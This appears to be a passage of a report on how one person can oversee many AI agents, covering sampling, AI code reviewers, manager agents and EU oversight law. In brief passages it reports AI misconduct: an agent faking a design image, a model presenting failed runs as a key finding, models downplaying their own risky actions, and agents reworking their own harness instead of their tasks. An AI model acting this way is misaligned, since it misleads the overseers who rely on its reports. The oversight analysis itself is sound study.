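A change's risk depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it could do and how easily someone could undo it. A wrong payment, for example, may be harder to reverse than a wrong button colour. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends extra checks for high-risk changes, such as security tests, approval from the people responsible for that code and a trial release to a few users. Amazon's Kiro team and the Claude Code team already vary their reviews in similar ways, but neither has published a comparison with reviewing every change equally.

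The main danger is putting a change in the wrong group. If one dangerous change ends up among the 90 that look safe, a random check of ten has a one-in-nine chance of including it.

Random checks are better at showing how common faults are. If 2% of changes are bad, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

The supervisor would have to check about 150 changes for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad change. A reviewer who misses 30% of them has only about a 51% chance of finding one in a sample of 50.

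Checking a sample of changes can reveal a problem but won't catch every error. If 20 out of 1,000 changes are bad, a sample of 50 will include one of them on average. The other 19 will get through unless that discovery leads someone to look further. Finding no bad changes in a sample of 50 is only mildly reassuring, since that would still happen about one time in 20 if nearly 6% of changes were bad. If only one change in 1,000 is bad, the sample has about a 5% chance of including it, so rare but disastrous faults need checks on every change that could cause them.

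The sample has to be random, because supervisors who choose what to check may pick the short or familiar changes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest auditing past decisions and planting known errors, which tests the reviewer instead of the agent. A reviewer who misses an error could then take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could also use to judge performance.

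### Breaks, rotation and shifts

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks and sharing long periods of supervision among several people, but they don't test any of these with people supervising agents. The research on vigilance and radiology gives some reason to expect a benefit, but the breast-screening specialists who chose their own breaks found as many cancers late in a session as early on. A fixed shift limit may therefore matter less for people who can set their own pace.

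Changing supervisors also takes time. If two people swap every 2 hours and the new one needs 5 minutes to understand each of four sessions, the handover takes 20 minutes, or a sixth of the shift. A handover takes less time when the agents have finished and someone has checked their work, because the new supervisor doesn't need an explanation of unfinished work.

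## Can AI reviewers take over part of the supervision?

A supervisor can use an AI reviewer in two ways. In double checking, the AI reviewer and a person both read every change, and either can stop it. In filtering, the AI reviewer reads everything and the person reads only the changes it flags. Double checking saves the person no reading, so a supervisor short of time will usually prefer filtering.

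### Double checking and filtering

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. The AI reviewer misses 20% of the harmful ones and the person misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, double checking lets through only the changes that both miss:

10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6

With filtering, the person never sees the two harmful changes that the AI reviewer misses, and wrongly approves 30% of the eight that it flags:

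2 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.4

A person working alone would let through three, so this filter makes things worse. But the person should do better with a shorter list. If the AI reviewer also flags 5% of the harmless changes, the person has 58 changes to read, and about one in seven is harmful instead of one in a hundred. They have more time for each, and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If their miss rate falls to 5%, the total is:

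2 + 8 × 0.05 = 2.4

Filtering works better than the person reviewing alone only if the person misses fewer than one in eight of the harmful changes on the list. Two other harmful changes never reached the list, so even a perfect reader would let them through.

The 0.6 also depends on the AI reviewer's flags being able to block a change. If the person can overrule the flags, and judges flagged changes no better than others, they will wrongly approve 2.4 of the eight, which brings the total to three, the same as without an AI reviewer.

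### How much AI reviewers miss

In recent tests, AI reviewers missed far more than 20% of known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight code review agents on 584 pull requests that each contained a known defect. The strongest agent found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

The table compares how many of the 10 harmful changes would get through with the AI reviewer in the example and with one that misses two thirds of them.

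| Arrangement | AI reviewer misses 20% | AI reviewer misses two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 3 | 3 |
| Double checking | 0.6 | 2 |
| Filtering, person misses 30% of flagged changes | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Filtering, person misses 5% of flagged changes | 2.4 | 6.8 |

The weaker AI reviewer is still useful as an extra reader, but it would be a very poor filter. The test may be harder than everyday review, because its defects come from bug reports about code that projects had already accepted. The best AI reviewers caught a third of these defects, all of which the projects' own checks had missed.

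An AI filter can help when it misses less than the person does. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86%.

False alarms are hard to count because a reviewer can reject a correct fix but point to a real defect in it. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three sizes of Claude model reviewed proposed bug fixes, some of which looked plausible but were wrong. Of the 232 rejections, 27 were of correct fixes. In 24 of those 27, the reviewer described a real defect, usually one that the project's official fix also had. A supervisor would still have to read each of these complaints and decide that the defect didn't matter for that change.

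AI reviewers also report bugs that don't exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 2024 research by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people did, but invented some too. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

Checking a random sample of the 942 unflagged changes in the example would rarely reveal what the AI reviewer missed, because only two of them are harmful. A team would learn more by planting 50 known faults, since a reviewer with a 20% miss rate would overlook about ten of them.

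### When both reviewers miss the same fault

Double checking works well only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If some harmful changes are hard for anyone to judge, the person might miss 60% of those that the AI reviewer misses, instead of 30%. Double checking would then let through 1.2 harmful changes instead of 0.6. If the person missed all of them, it would let through two, as many as the AI reviewer would alone.

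In Anthropic's permission experiment, the tester and the automatic check missed the same dangerous commands slightly more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, 110 got past both, compared with an expected 100 or so.

Two AI systems may overlap much more. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that models from the same family share much of their design and training data. Without a separate statement of what the person wanted, the reviewer also can check only the code. It may confirm that a refund program runs correctly without knowing that the money should have gone to a different account.

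Using another company's model as a reviewer may help less than expected. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors. The figure doesn't carry over directly to code review, which isn't multiple choice. Even a second review by the same model can find something new. In the paper's own measurements, only 52.2% of the findings from two such reviews appeared in both, though some of the others may be false alarms.

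Many AI reviews of AI-written code come from the product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests with both an AI author and an AI reviewer. In 84% of them, the same product did both jobs, although it may have used different models for each. The study measured comments and speed, so it doesn't show how many defects these reviews missed.

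Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models were less likely to report risky or incorrect actions when the conversation presented those actions as their own. Starting the review in a new session can reduce this problem but may not remove it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of related models, even after researchers accounted for quality. A reviewer with that bias might reject a person's correction and keep the agent's mistake.

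Outside software development, an AI reviewer may lack the same practical skill as the worker. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI agent that faked a picture of a 3D design. Catching the fake required opening the design file and inspecting its shape. An AI judge that can't reliably use the design software won't do that.

On the other hand, AI reviewers will do tedious checks that people often skip. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge human and AI reviews of research papers. One of the reviewed papers claimed to have repeated a test 1,000 times at random, but an AI reviewer read the code and found that it ran only 68 fixed versions. An AI reviewer like this is a valuable second check because its mistakes are so different from a person's.

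### What happened in open-source projects

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They compared each project's reviews before it used generative AI reviewers, after it added simpler ones, and after it added agents that could look up context and run tools.

Decisions became faster in two of the three groups of projects. Projects that gradually adopted AI review went from 8.5 days per thousand lines of code to 6.0, and those that moved quickly to agents went from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on the simpler AI reviewers didn't speed up significantly. Dividing by length makes long changes look quicker to review, and agents often reviewed the longer ones. But in the two faster groups, reviews that an agent started were less likely to take more than two days, so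 length probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up.

The reviews didn't get better by the study's measure, which counted warning signs such as very large changes or missing context. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and in 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, which was triggered when the same reviewer had handled at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer assigned to every pull request in a project will trigger it automatically. The study didn't count missed defects, so it provides little evidence on whether AI reviewers miss more of them.

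It does show how double checking can weaken. In most of the reviews that agents started, an agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. That change had two reviewers, but the person may have relied largely on the agent's account.

Developers also leave many AI comments unanswered. In the same team's earlier study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 85% to 87% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended with its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. The agents' suggestions may have been poor, or nobody may have considered them. The data end in November 2025, so newer AI reviewers may do better.

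### Agents that manage other agents

An agent can also divide up a job, start other agents on the parts, check their results and report to the person. Most of Boris Cherny's tens of thousands of agents get their instructions from another Claude in roughly this way. The person then hears only about the problems that the managing agent reports.

Adding layers of management hides more. If each manager fails to pass on 20% of the problems that reach it, one layer keeps two out of ten from the person, and two layers keep back 3.6:

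10 − 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.6

A manager agent that fixes problems itself can make up for some of this. But it also wrote the other agents' instructions, so if it misunderstood the goal, they will all work towards the wrong one, and it will judge their results against that same wrong goal. A separate reviewer that has the person's original request is more likely to notice the mistake.

A new model can also disrupt a working setup. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Yegge (2026) says that Gas Town, his system for running many agents, worked very well until a new version of Claude Opus came out. The agents then kept adjusting Gas Town itself instead of doing their work. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, so a good record with one model is a weak reason to trust its successor.

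### Should people stop reviewing code?

Steve Yegge, a programmer who writes about AI coding, expects human code review to be "completely done and gone" by 2027, except where security audits require it. He runs fleets of agents on his own online game, and companies pay him to teach his methods.

He may be right about how little code people will read. At the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, automated review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the order to double output. The Claude Code team has also cut back human review, and the share of changes it reverts has not risen.

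There is much less evidence that AI reviewers can catch what people catch. The best ones tested by Pereira and colleagues missed two thirds of the defects. According to figures from the software vendor Faros AI, quoted in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), incidents per pull request rose by 243% and unreviewed merges by 31% as teams went from low to high AI use. These figures don't show how much of the rise in incidents came from skipping review, but they are a reason to doubt that every team can copy the Claude Code team's results. Yegge's own game still requires a great deal of his focus and taste, so he seems to expect people to keep judging the product after they stop reading its code.

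Osmani thinks the amount of review should depend on what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be used and how many people need to understand it. He has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests on his open-source projects. The calculations above support this approach, because the two harmful changes that slip past a filter could be ugly buttons or wrong payments. A team could filter changes that are easy to undo and double check the rest. It is safer to decide this partly by fixed rules, such as always having a person read payment code, because an AI system that sorts by risk can miss the same danger as the AI reviewer.

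People also still need to judge whether the work does what they wanted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment with too small a budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer that only compared the report with the data would have found the numbers correct. Epoch does partly automate its basic charts now, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Reliable results on a specific task are a better reason to remove a human check than a general belief that models have become good enough.

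Others want a person to check every change, as Mergify still does. Independent double checking lets through the fewest harmful changes in the example, which supports their view as long as the person has time to read each change. Someone with 5 hours for 1,000 changes has 18 seconds for each, compared with about 5 minutes for each of the 58 that a filter would flag. Few projects seem to have a person check every change that agents make. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found a recorded human review on only 16% of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects.

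Reading every change is more realistic for a small team or for the riskiest part of a large team's work. To reduce the risk of automation bias, the person should read the change before opening the AI reviewer's report.

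## Is legally required human oversight still meaningful when one person supervises many agents?

The law requires a human supervisor for some uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules for what that supervisor must be able to do, and data protection law already restricts some decisions that no person has really considered. Neither limits how many agents one person may supervise.

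### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The Act splits the work between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
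- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or overrule what it produces
- halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar

The item on automation bias is the weakest, because an overseer can be fully aware of the problem and still have it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Beyond that, the article leaves them free to organise their own staff.

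A company could therefore assign one person to four systems or to forty. The law requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risk, so an absurd ratio could still break it, but someone would have to show that the overseer couldn't do the job. Many companies aren't ready to discuss whether their overseers can. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

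The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers in one case, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't limit how many matches each person may check in a day, so two tired people with a thousand matches each would still satisfy it.

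### When the duties begin and what they cover

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendments did not change Articles 14 or 26.

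| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside safety approval | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider that replaces the underlying model every few months may find it hard to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

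Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list of uses as exhaustive, though the guidelines will not be binding even when final.

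Writing software is not on the list, so most of the coding agents that developers run in parallel probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26. These articles don't require anyone to oversee an agent that repairs a shop's website, even if it runs unattended overnight. The company using it has only a general duty to support its staff's AI literacy, which the 2026 amendments also weakened. Employers must still take measures that help staff develop AI literacy, but they no longer have to aim for a sufficient level.

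Three points in the draft guidelines could bring more agents within the rules. According to the European Commission, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them. A company can also become a provider by using a general agent for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants.

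Agents that work together count as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent collects job applications, another extracts each applicant's experience, a third scores it and a fourth drafts the rejections, the company can't avoid the rules by arguing that the first two only prepare documents. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either, because the European Commission treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

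### When a person's involvement is only a token

While the AI Act requires a capable overseer, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, addresses whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

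Under the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" as a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without actually influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

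In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

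The same reasoning could apply when agents make recommendations and a person has the final say. If forty agents each recommend whether to grant a loan and the supervisor nearly always agrees, a court may find that the agents made the decisions. The company would then need one of the exceptions and the safeguards that come with it. But the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle how much attention an employee must give to the company's own system.

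Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful, and could in principle set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. The Act also gives British companies less reason to pretend that a person was involved, because it made solely automated decisions easier to use lawfully, provided people can contest them. The limits are tighter where sensitive data is involved.

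Like Annex III, these laws mostly do not cover software development, because merging a code change is not a decision about a person. They matter more for agents that handle loans, job applications or benefits.

### Three hundred thousand claims at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known case of people signing off on decisions without reviewing them comes from American health insurance. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. Software checked whether Cigna accepted the claimed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds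 on each.

That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. If they had spent 5 minutes on each claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly twelve people working full-time for a year.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It has also described PxDx as simple code-matching software that doesn't use AI.

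This reply is partly reasonable. If a claim fails a fixed rule about codes, there may be little for a doctor to judge, and 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, not a timed reading of each file. But a patient who has had the treatment can still be billed for it. And if the decision needed no medical judgement, the doctor's name on it misled patients about how Cigna had reached it.

Whether the proposals come from a code-matching program or from forty AI agents makes little difference to the overseer. In both cases, the company can produce a record showing that a qualified person approved every decision. The EU's AI Act might not have covered the practice either, because the use it lists for private health insurance is assessing risk and setting prices, which doesn't obviously include paying claims.

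### Forty agents and 24 seconds

Suppose one person supervises 40 agents that process applications for financial help, and each agent makes 30 consequential decisions a day:

40 × 30 = 1,200 decisions

8 × 60 × 60 / 1,200 = 24 seconds per decision

This is twenty times as long as Cigna's doctors took, but it is still very little time. It also assumes that the person never takes a break, answers a message or has to remember which case is which. European air traffic planners allow 42 minutes an hour for a controller's timed tasks. Under that limit, the time drops to about 17 seconds. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically spent longer than that on the fuller permission prompt and still approved some unsafe requests.

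If reviewing an application properly takes 5 minutes, reviewing 1,200 a day takes 100 hours. That would require more than twelve people working without a pause, or about eighteen with the air traffic allowance. One person could review the decisions of three agents, or two with the allowance.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, would apparently prefer that organisations hire enough people to check each action. Its guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025), which is not legally binding, acknowledges that a person often can't intervene in every action when there are very many of them. For high-risk uses, it still usually recommends that a person validate each action, "even if the volume of actions is high". It is wary of reviewing actions only after the system has taken them, because the harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. One of its two examples is a system that proposes welfare payments, where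 an official should examine the applications one by one.

This position is defensible if employers treat it as a rule about staffing. If they keep one official and only add the approval button, that official has 24 seconds for each family.

### Can people do what the rules ask of them?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without a person, some stressed that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

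Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what policies requiring human oversight expect of them, because they defer to bad recommendations, overrule good ones and struggle to tell the difference. Green also argues that these policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, since an agency can answer every objection by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. If the system goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that person.

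He would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works before adopting it. The public would then get to review and approve the plan. For the official supervising 40 agents, the agency would first have to run a trial at that workload.

Green wrote about government algorithms, many of which produced a single score for an official to consider. His argument seems to apply more strongly to agents, which leave far more to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite him in a similar criticism of current governance frameworks, which list overseers' duties but include little about whether overseers can realistically carry them out at each decision.

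Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful and propose four conditions that oversight must meet to reduce risk. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. All four depend on the design of the system and the working environment as well as on the person.

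The official with 40 agents might meet the first condition if the stop button works. With 24 seconds per case, they fail the second condition for nearly every decision. Their self-control may last only until the afternoon. Their intentions depend largely on the employer, since someone with a target of 1,200 cases has a strong reason to want to find no problems in any of them.

In Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer who meets all the conditions is also morally responsible for what happens. So an employer can't fairly hold the official responsible for a wrong payment that the official had no time to notice, whatever the approval log shows.

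The two papers disagree less than it first appears. Green accepts oversight that is supported by evidence, and Sterz and colleagues describe conditions that many real jobs don't meet. In practice, they differ on the burden of proof, which Green seems right to place on the organisation that wants to use the system, because it chooses the number of agents and holds the records that would show whether the overseer was coping.

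### A person who can stop the system

An overseer can be useful without judging every decision. Suppose the 40 agents normally get 1% of their decisions wrong, and a faulty update raises this to 10%. The official examines a random 50 of the 1,200 decisions for 5 minutes each, which takes just over 4 hours, and halts the system if at least three are wrong.

If the official recognises every error, this rule has an 89% chance of stopping the faulty system on the first day. It would also stop a normal system by chance on about one day in 70. An official who spent 24 seconds on every case might well miss the change.

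The same method is nearly useless to an individual applicant, because a random sample misses most errors. Families whose cases it misses need another remedy, such as the right under data protection law to contest the decision and have a person look at it. That right helps only those who realise something has gone wrong and have the energy to complain.

So a person with a stop button can protect the public from a system that is failing generally, but not from its ordinary mistakes. Where a single mistake would be disastrous, such as a wrong insulin dose in AESIA's other example, someone still has to check each decision before it takes effect.

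The AI Act leaves room for both kinds of oversight. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which would make little sense if they had to approve everything. The draft European standard on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses for reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. Another clause covers cases where it isn't technically possible for a person to intervene in real time.

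Stopping agents is also harder than stopping a machine. An agent that halts halfway through a batch of payments may leave some families paid twice and others not at all, so the "safe state" in Article 14 has to be designed in advance. If an agent has started other agents, halting it may leave them running. The official also needs to know whether the stop button halts one agent or all 40, and whether they will get in trouble for pressing it.

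### What a regulator could measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The official with 40 agents could pass most checklists, because there is a trained person, a written procedure and a stop button. A regulator who wanted to know more could look at four measures.

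| Measure | What a bad result suggests | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Nobody could have read the file | The file was open but unread |
| Share of decisions overruled | The reviewer rarely influences the result | The reviewer overrules the wrong ones |
| Planted errors caught | The reviewer misses faults | Real faults are harder to see |
| Time to halt the system | Harm continues after someone notices it | Nobody notices in the first place |

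Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, and the easiest to interpret when it is extremely short, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in 1.2 seconds. A regulator should look at the spread as well as the average, since a reviewer might spend 10 minutes on each of 30 cases and approve the other 1,170 with a few clicks.

The share of decisions overruled, like the approval rate for permission prompts, means little unless the regulator also knows how often the system is wrong. If an independent audit finds errors in 5% of the agents' decisions, or 60 a day, an official who overrules six a day catches at most a tenth of the errors. AESIA recommends that systems record both the action the AI proposed and the one the person took. Those records would show how often the official overrules the agents, but not how often the agents are wrong.

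Planted errors measure the reviewer's ability most directly. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. It would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real error. But people may behave differently in a test. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far fewer planted cancers in the laboratory than in their normal work. A safer way to test people at work would be to show them a false case but have the software block it from taking effect, as Anthropic did when it replaced the text of permission prompts.

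The test also has to match the workload of the job, since a reviewer who catches most planted errors with one agent running may catch few with 40. And it needs enough planted errors for the regulator to estimate the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 35 out of 50 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

An unannounced drill is the best way to test the power to halt. Together, the 40 agents make 2.5 decisions a minute. If the official takes an hour to notice a fault and another 10 minutes to get permission and stop every agent, 175 more decisions go through. Cutting the 10 minutes to one would prevent only about 22 of them, so noticing the fault sooner matters much more than stopping the agents faster.

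The draft European standard may eventually require some of this. Its table of contents lists clauses on reaction times, overload, reviewing who is assigned to oversee what, and testing for automation bias. The public could comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard are legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the wording of the overload clause could matter more than anything in Article 14. A rule requiring companies to test how many agents each of their supervisors can oversee would work better than a fixed limit, which would ignore how much work each agent creates.

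An employer that used AI to score how carefully its supervisors review agents' work would have to assign someone to oversee that AI system too, because Annex III lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk.
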